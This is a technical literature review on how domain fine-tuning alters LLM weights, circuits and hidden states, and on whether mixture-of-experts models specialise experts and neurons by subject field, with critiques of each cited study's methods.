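Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, measured changes in connections as well as components. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical tasks that the models had done poorly on, and used gradients to find the most important connections. The set of important components changed little, but the set of connections changed two to three times as much. Some of this difference probably comes from the comparison itself, because a component can stay in the set when most of its connections are replaced. Even so, a stable set of components doesn't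 mean that they still work together in the same way.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used activation patching, which captures indirect effects, to compare base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They copied hidden states between paired statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and mapped where this changed the model's judgement from false to true. In the Llama models, the maps for the base and instruction-trained versions had correlations of 0.98 or more. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because certain positions have high values on any patching map.

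Hidden states copied from the base model into the trained model nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The trained model could still use the old representations, and it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. The training was general, so these results don't show what medical or legal training would add.

### How far the weights move

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared the parameters of medical models with those of the models they came from. They define a tuning vector as

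tuning vector = parameters after fine-tuning − parameters before

The cosine similarity between the parameters before and after fine-tuning was 0.9975 for Aloe Alpha, a medical version of Llama 3 8B, and 0.9998 for Aloe Beta, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B. If fine-tuning left the overall length of the parameter vector unchanged, the difference between the old and new vectors is about 7 per cent of that length for Aloe Alpha and 2 per cent for Aloe Beta. These changes are small, but the figures don't show that they are confined to a small part of the model, because a slight change to every parameter could give the same cosine similarity.

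Subtracting the tuning vector from the specialist should restore the original model, which averaged 69.5 per cent on ten medical tests when tested separately. But Aloe Alpha's average fell from 72.4 to 25.3 per cent after subtraction. The share of answers in a valid format also fell, from 99.6 to 54.7 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the original. Most of the drop in the average therefore probably comes from how Tanwar and colleagues prompted the restored model, not from lost medical knowledge.

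On the separate tests, which give a better estimate of the effect of fine-tuning, Aloe Alpha gained 3.0 points and Aloe Beta gained 4.9. General instruction training alone added 3.1 points to the Qwen model that Aloe Beta was built on, so part of Aloe Beta's gain may come from following instructions better.

The researchers also switched off the neurons that were most active on medical articles. Switching off the top 1 per cent lowered medical test scores by an average of 20 per cent of their original value, and switching off the top 5 per cent lowered them by 62.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that a small set of neurons carries important medical information.

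The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it has no random-neuron control and no tests from other fields. Removing the same number of random neurons might do as much harm, and the removed neurons could be equally important for law or ordinary English. Armstrong and colleagues left the most active neurons out of their sets for that reason. The larger drop could also reflect a general breakdown, since a model that falls from 75 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions loses 67 per cent of its score.

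### New directions or the shape of a matrix

Tanwar and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning uses directions that were already important in the model. For each weight matrix, they found enough of the main output directions to rebuild it with 5 per cent error. They then measured how much of the tuning vector lay within those directions. In Aloe Alpha, the share was 0.75 to 0.97 for attention matrices and 0.98 for the matrix out of the feed-forward block, but only 0.28 for the two matrices into the block. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing directions in attention and writes new ones into the feed-forward blocks.

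The shapes of the matrices alone could produce this pattern. Each matrix leading into the block in Llama 3 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so its outputs span at most 4,096 of 14,336 directions, or 29 per cent. A random change would on average have no more than 29 per cent of its squared length within those directions, and the medical change had 28 per cent. (The published formula compares lengths, but the published energies match shares of squared length.) In Qwen2.5-7B the limit is 19 per cent, and the medical change had 20 to 21 per cent. The matrix leading out of the block in Llama has only 4,096 output directions and uses nearly all of them, so almost any change would lie within them.

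The tuning vectors for medicine were also perpendicular to those for mathematics and code. This is weak evidence that the fields occupy separate places, because two random vectors with billions of coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular.

### Shifts in hidden states

Parameters can change without much effect on the hidden states for a given text, so researchers also compare the hidden states directly. One study compared base, instruction-tuned and domain-adapted versions of several model families in law and medicine. The hidden states shifted between versions, usually most in the domain-adapted models. The versions were generally easy to tell apart, especially in law, but the size of the shift varied by model.

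One of its two measures reduces the hidden states to their first two principal components, draws the smallest convex outline around each model's points and calculates the distance between the outlines' centres. The reduction discards all other directions, including any that separate right from wrong answers. Unusually large coordinates may also dominate the two remaining components.

The outline is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a thousand points fill a square between 0 and 1 on both axes. Adding one point at (10, 0.5) moves the centre of the outline from 0.5 to 3.4 on the horizontal axis but hardly changes the average of the points. The distance could therefore reflect a few unusual texts, and even a real shift could come from a new answer style.

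The second measure, DeepScan, ranks each activation against the same coordinate's values on a reference set, then searches for the group of texts and coordinates with the most unusual values (*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, 2023). It isn't limited to two components, and it can find a change that affects only some texts. But the search will find a most unusual group in any data, so the score needs to be compared with ordinary variation. The score also doesn't show what the change means.

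*Delta Activations* (2025) tested more directly whether shifts reflect the training domain. It measured how fine-tuning changed models' hidden states on a fixed set of prompts, and found that models trained on the same domain clustered together. Eight medical models also clustered by which of four datasets they were trained on. These clusters were clearer with generic prompts (silhouette score 0.66) than with medical ones (0.53). Fine-tuning therefore has a detectable effect on hidden states even when the prompt has nothing to do with medicine. The datasets differ in format as well as content, so this effect may partly reflect style.

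Results also depend on which texts are used and what is measured. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that instruction tuning changed late layers on instruction prompts but not on web text. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found that the domain traces they measured stayed largely stable after fine-tuning.

### Reweighting or too little training

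The evidence so far fits the idea that specialist training mainly reweights what a model already has, but it fits equally well with the idea that these models had too little training to reorganise. Even at 1,000 tokens each, UltraMedical's 410,000 instructions would total about 0.4 billion tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion in Llama 3.1's original training. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) explains that Aloe Beta's developers used supervised fine-tuning partly to avoid the cost of continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of ordinary text from the field. The 7-billion-parameter version took about 490 GPU hours to train.

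Qwen's own coding and mathematics models did go through long continued pretraining. Judging by figures from Tanwar and colleagues, the change to one of the matrices leading into the feed-forward blocks was about 60 times as large in these models as in Aloe Beta, measured by length. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to what heavier specialisation does. In the coding and mathematics models, 33 to 46 per cent of the change to the matrices leading into the block lay within the main existing directions, compared with the 19 per cent expected by chance, so a large change can still build on existing structure.

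The layers most important for mathematics also appear to stay the same after fine-tuning. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics. The same layers mattered in the base models and in versions trained further on instructions, on another model's solutions, or with reinforcement learning. No single layer was as important for trivia questions.

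These layers are not necessarily specific to mathematics. If removing a layer cuts the chance of getting each step right to 80 per cent, a one-step answer is still right 80 per cent of the time, but an eight-step solution only 17 per cent. The stability across versions is more convincing, though a layer can stay important while the computation inside it changes.

Studies of continued pretraining find larger changes, but in small models. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on invented biographies, so the facts were certain to be new. They used gradients to trace the connections involved in recalling these facts. Early in training, the set of important connections changed quickly, and heads that extract the answer appeared in the middle and upper layers. Later, the set became more stable while recall continued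 to improve, which the researchers attribute to richer representations in the lower layers. When they held the set of connections fixed, sets taken just after the transition between these phases or at the end of training ultimately performed 54 per cent better on average than sets taken before the transition.

Training on new facts can therefore change how components are connected as well as their strength. But the biographies followed templates and covered only five relations, such as birth date and employer, so some of the new connections may have helped process the templates. A real medical corpus would also mostly extend knowledge a model already has. Ou and colleagues found that their models learned new facts faster when they had already learned something about the person.

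*Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) found that training on real pathology reports and legal text, which were new to this small Finnish encoder, changed its representations drastically, while more familiar text changed them little. The study's main measure, CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among texts before and after training. It ignores rotation. If all the hidden states rotated together by 90 degrees, CKA would show no change, even though each vector would have moved by 1.4 times its length.

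Hidden states can also move a long way without the model losing or replacing its knowledge. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) followed models through seven rounds of training. The training method that moved the hidden states for mathematical text furthest, by 97 per cent of their original size, also improved predictions of that text most. As measured by CKA, a different method changed those hidden states most.

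To separate the effect of the field from that of the amount of training, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on equal amounts of medical, legal and general text. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled medical version of their own, but the resulting models were not reliable enough for their experiments.

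## Whether experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by field

Medical fine-tuning mostly adjusts components that a general model already has. But those general models were dense, meaning that they use all their parameters on every token, so they had no built-in divisions that could hold medical knowledge separately. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts are therefore an obvious place to look for a separation between fields, and researchers can record which ones process a medical text. Experts process text from some fields more often than text from others, but few serve a single field, and the division between fields is clearer in the neurons inside them.

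### How the router chooses experts

In an MoE layer, several experts replace the single feed-forward block. The router, usually just one matrix, multiplies the token's hidden state to get a score sᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all experts j)

Only the k experts with the highest weights process the token:

layer output = sum of gᵢ × (output of expert i) over the k chosen experts

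Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so only the first two experts process the token. Some models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so it never sends a whole medical question to one expert.

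In each layer, Mixtral 8x7B routes each token to 2 of 8 experts, gpt-oss-20b to 4 of 32, OLMoE-1B-7B to 8 of 64 and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8 of 128. Some models, such as DeepSeek-MoE-16B, also have shared experts that process every token.

Without intervention, the router tends to send most inputs to a few experts during training, which leaves the rest undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss when the router uses experts unevenly.

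### Early disagreement over topic and syntax

The first results seemed to conflict. The report on Mistral AI's Mixtral model (2024) counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a large text collection with labelled sources such as ArXiv, PubMed and GitHub. Lasy and colleagues recount that it found little variation by source and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. But according to Zhou and colleagues, the report on OLMoE (2024) described experts with preferences for certain domains.

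Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source they calculated

routing preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

If legal text makes up 5 per cent of the corpus and 15 per cent of an expert's tokens, that expert's preference for legal text is 3. Most values were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher values for GitHub or ArXiv. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

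This is evidence against experts that each handle one source, but a text's source is only a rough guide to its field. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object that such counts give each document a single label, although the router chooses experts for each token. A mathematics problem may contain a long story about buying apples, and every word of the story is counted as mathematics.

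A smaller comparison points the other way. *MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) compared the most-used experts for biomedical and legal prompts in the last layer of three models. Six of the top eight differed in OLMoE, one of two in JetMoE and two of six in DeepSeek-MoE. In OLMoE, two random sets of eight would differ in seven on average, so the two fields shared almost as few experts as random sets would. But the study used only five prompts per field and did not compare two sets of legal prompts, whose most-used experts might have differed almost as much.

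### Related topics or unrelated ones

Lasy and colleagues think earlier researchers looked for the wrong kind of specialisation. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, these topics are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, while under the superposed specialisation hypothesis they are unrelated.

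They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. The first extends the superposition argument from neurons to experts. Topics that seldom occur together should be able to share an expert with little interference. Almost no token involves both bruises and diodes, so one expert could transform tokens about bruises in one way and tokens about diodes in another. But this argument ignores a possible benefit of grouping related topics. Anatomy and surgery may need some of the same facts, which an expert that handled both could store once.

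The second reason is load balancing. Training processes texts in batches. If a batch contained only a few documents, most of them medical, the load-balancing penalty would push the router to spread medical tokens over all the experts. OLMoE's batches were too large for this, since each contained 4 million tokens, enough for thousands of documents. But the argument would still apply if the training software calculated the penalty separately on small pieces of each batch.

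Load balancing limits how far an expert can specialise in one field, even when batches are large. With perfectly even use, each OLMoE expert processes 8/64, or 12.5 per cent, of all tokens. If medicine makes up 2 per cent of the training text, an expert that processed every medical token would also have to process many other tokens to reach 12.5 per cent. Those could come from biology as easily as from electronics.

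### Eleven clusters per expert

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features that lead the router to choose each expert. They used the expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to exceed to be chosen. In the four-expert example, the second expert has a score of 1 and must exceed the third expert's 0, so its margin is 1. The third must exceed the second's score, so its margin is −1. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature raised the margin, then ranked the features by how much larger this effect was on tokens sent to the expert than on other tokens.

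A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert specialised in one domain, its 20 most predictive features should all fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while random assignment would give about 16.6. One randomly selected expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components.

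Expecting each expert to cover a single cluster is strict, because with 50 clusters and 32 experts, some experts would have two even if topics were divided perfectly. Eleven clusters per expert is still far too many for the domain hypothesis. The figure for random assignment is less certain because it assumes clusters of equal size. If ten clusters held 70 per cent of the features, random sets of 20 features would cover only about 13 clusters. The experts may therefore be closer to random than they appear from the published figures. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would show whether they are.

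Classifiers that used the features also predicted the router's choices much better than a method that counts which tokens each expert usually receives. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for token counting. Turning the features into prose lost much of this accuracy. The researchers' method, RouterInterp, uses each expert's top 45 features to write a description of it, and a second language model uses the description to predict when the expert is active. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, while always predicting "active" would score 0.26.

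### One expert per feature, many features per expert

Zhuo and colleagues reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B specialise in recognisable subfields. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46. A layer's output is a weighted sum over its chosen experts, and an active feature is a linear function of that output plus a constant. They could therefore split each activation exactly:

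feature activation = constant + sum of gⱼ × (encoder direction · output of expert j) over the chosen experts

If three experts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a feature, their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The researchers ignored negative contributions, averaged the shares over a large body of text, and rescaled the averages to add up to 100 per cent for each feature. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if its final share was at least 20 per cent.

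Depending on the layer, 85 to 93 per cent of features had one or two dominant experts, and 57 to 62 per cent had exactly one. The threshold for dominance is low, because an expert with a 25 per cent share counts as the only dominant one if many others split the rest. The figures for single tokens are more convincing. At layer 30, the leading expert supplied an average of 51 per cent of the positive contributions to a feature, although the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent.

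Some of this concentration may reflect how narrow the features are. One of them is active only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard programming routine. If the router treats such tokens alike, the same expert will process nearly all of them. Each feature in a dictionary of a million narrow features could then have few dominant experts even if the model did not divide its experts by field.

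This finding is compatible with Lasy and colleagues' because one concerns the number of experts per feature and the other concerns the features of each expert. With a million features and 128 experts, each expert would have about 8,000 features on average even if every feature belonged to exactly one expert, and those 8,000 need not concern the same subject. For example, the feature for binary search belongs to expert 72 at layer 30, whose features also cover exercise and muscles, so you can't tell from the expert alone whether the text is about programming or fitness.

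Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each expert at layer 30 from the most frequent words in the descriptions of that expert's features. The table shows some of the labels.

| Theme | Labels of individual experts |
|---|---|
| Medicine | "medical treatment and healthcare advice"; "medical anatomy and physiology terminology"; "biomedical genetics and disease terminology" |
| Law | "legal documents and proceedings"; "legal documents, citations, and American history" |
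| Chemistry | "chemistry terminology and notation"; "chemical and algebraic notation" |
| Mixed | "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness"; "programming string manipulation and recipes"; "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" |

Six of the 128 labels mention medicine or biomedicine, so medicine has no single location even within this one layer. GPT-5.5 also sorted the labels into eleven groups. Computing got 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and page layout) got 21, mathematics and reasoning got 20, and society and law together got five. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that the group sizes follow each field's share of the training text, but Qwen's developers have not published those shares.

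The labels probably make experts look purer than they are, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to keep each label within nine words and drop minor themes that didn't fit. In a closer check of four experts, 59 to 87 per cent of each expert's sampled features matched its main theme. For the clearest specialist, 87 per cent of the features concerned Java programming, compared with 2 per cent for a sample from the other experts, so the superposed hypothesis does not describe every expert. But the four experts were chosen as examples, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has two to four times as many experts per layer as the models that Lasy and colleagues studied, so each expert may need to cover fewer topics.

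### Broad fields or narrow tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad fields or single tokens. For each expert, they found the 20 passages where it added the largest vector to the hidden state. They then gave a language model these passages and the output words the expert promoted in them, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence.

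One expert in layer 4 of OLMoE mostly processes text from legal and patent documents, a specialty close to a field. Another, in the last layer, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. An expert in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Herbst and colleagues also sorted the model's output vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and compared the words that each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, experts differed from the average much more with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones. They take this as evidence for narrow specialists, but finer categories tend to give larger differences in any case. For example, if an expert promotes more drug names than average and correspondingly fewer disease names, the two changes cancel out when drugs and diseases share one medical cluster,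 but not when they have separate clusters. A small difference from the average with broad clusters would be evidence against broad specialists, but a larger difference with narrow clusters than with broad ones is not.

Most of the descriptions scored above 0.8 in their test, but Lasy and colleagues point out that half of the test passages were positive examples, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. The positive passages were also among those that activated the expert most strongly. In Lasy and colleagues' own test, with more varied passages and 15 per cent positives, the same labelling method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE.

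The choice of passages may explain why the two groups describe experts so differently. An expert with a dozen unrelated functions will get a neat label if one function accounts for its 20 strongest passages. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can then be correct for those passages but omit most of what the expert does.

### The neurons inside the experts

An expert in these models contains roughly 500 to 1,500 neurons, and different neurons could serve different fields. Zhou and colleagues tested this in six MoE models with a method called routing-aware magnitude profiling. A neuron's effect on a token depends on its activation, on the router's weight for its expert, and on the length of the vector that it adds to the output. They combine these as

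importance = √(sum over tokens of (router weight × activation)²) × length of the neuron's output vector

Suppose a neuron has activations of 2 and 3 on two tokens, the router weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and the neuron's output vector has length 2. Multiplying each activation by its router weight gives 1 and 0.6. The squares of these products sum to 1.36, so the neuron's importance is √1.36 × 2, or about 2.3. Tokens that the router sends to other experts add nothing to the sum.

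They used nine groups of text: open-ended and multiple-choice material for general conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, plus open-ended code. None covered law or finance. For each group, they took two separate samples of 64 documents, and for each sample they kept the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer. The table shows the percentage of neurons that two of these sets share, as a range across the six models. Two random sets of the same size would share about 6 per cent.

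| Text used | Two samples from one group | Samples from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| All nine groups | 58–74% | 15–24% |
| Open-ended groups only | 57–74% | 14–21% |
| Multiple-choice groups only | 59–75% | 17–25% |
| All groups, but only tokens found in every sample | 72–86% | 29–48% |

Question format also affects which neurons matter, but it can't explain the difference between subjects, which is just as large when all the text has the same format.

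Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this gap. When the researchers counted only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every sample, different groups shared more neurons, but most of the gap remained. So the same common token involves different neurons in medical and mathematical text. This control removes the direct effect of vocabulary but not its indirect effect through the surrounding words, because a token's hidden state still carries information about them.

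The two samples from each group also came from the same datasets, so some of their similarity may come from the writing style of those datasets. The best check is to compare the two medical groups, which have different formats and mostly different sources. In five of the six models, these two groups shared 41 to 52 per cent of their neurons, more than any other pair of groups.

### How fields map onto experts

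The neurons for each group cluster in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at exclusive neurons, which are in the top set for only one of the nine groups. They identified the experts where a group had significantly more than its overall share of these neurons. These experts made up 13 to 23 per cent of a layer on average but held 66 to 83 per cent of the group's exclusive neurons.

The router also chose these experts more often on new text from the same group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40 per cent of the routing choices for their own group and 14 per cent for other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE the figures were 27 and 23 per cent, so the size of the difference varies a lot between models.

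Routing alone produces some of the pattern among neurons, since a neuron can't score highly for medicine if the router rarely sends medical tokens to its expert. The researchers calculated that the sets for different groups would share 29 to 49 per cent of their neurons if the neurons in each expert kept the same order of importance for every group. The sets actually shared 15 to 24 per cent, so different fields also use different neurons within the experts they share.

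This explains much of the early disagreement. Suppose an expert has 60 neurons that matter mainly for medicine, 20 for code and 20 for conversation. The router may send it more medical tokens than average, which a study of preferences will detect, but a count of all its tokens by field will still look mixed, as in the Mixtral report.

Specialisation by field is therefore easier to see in neurons than in experts, although neurons separate the fields only partly. Only 28 to 40 per cent of the neurons in each top set were exclusive to one group, so most of the neurons that mattered for one group also mattered for another. An expert indicates, at best, that some fields are more likely than others.

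To test whether these neurons are causally selective, Zhou and colleagues set each group's top 10 per cent of neurons to zero and ran the models on matching tasks. Without the mathematics neurons, accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell to about 1 per cent or less in all six models. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it far less. Removing medical neurons lowered scores on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, by 5 to 38 points in five models. The score rose in the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE, because the original model had answered "maybe" to nearly every question and the altered model did not.

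The models clearly need these neurons, but the researchers did not test whether removing the medical neurons also harms mathematics, or the reverse. Scores near zero may also mean that a model can no longer write a usable answer in any field. Evidence about experts has a similar gap. Lasy and colleagues cite work that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, but this does not show that the remaining experts are used only for code.
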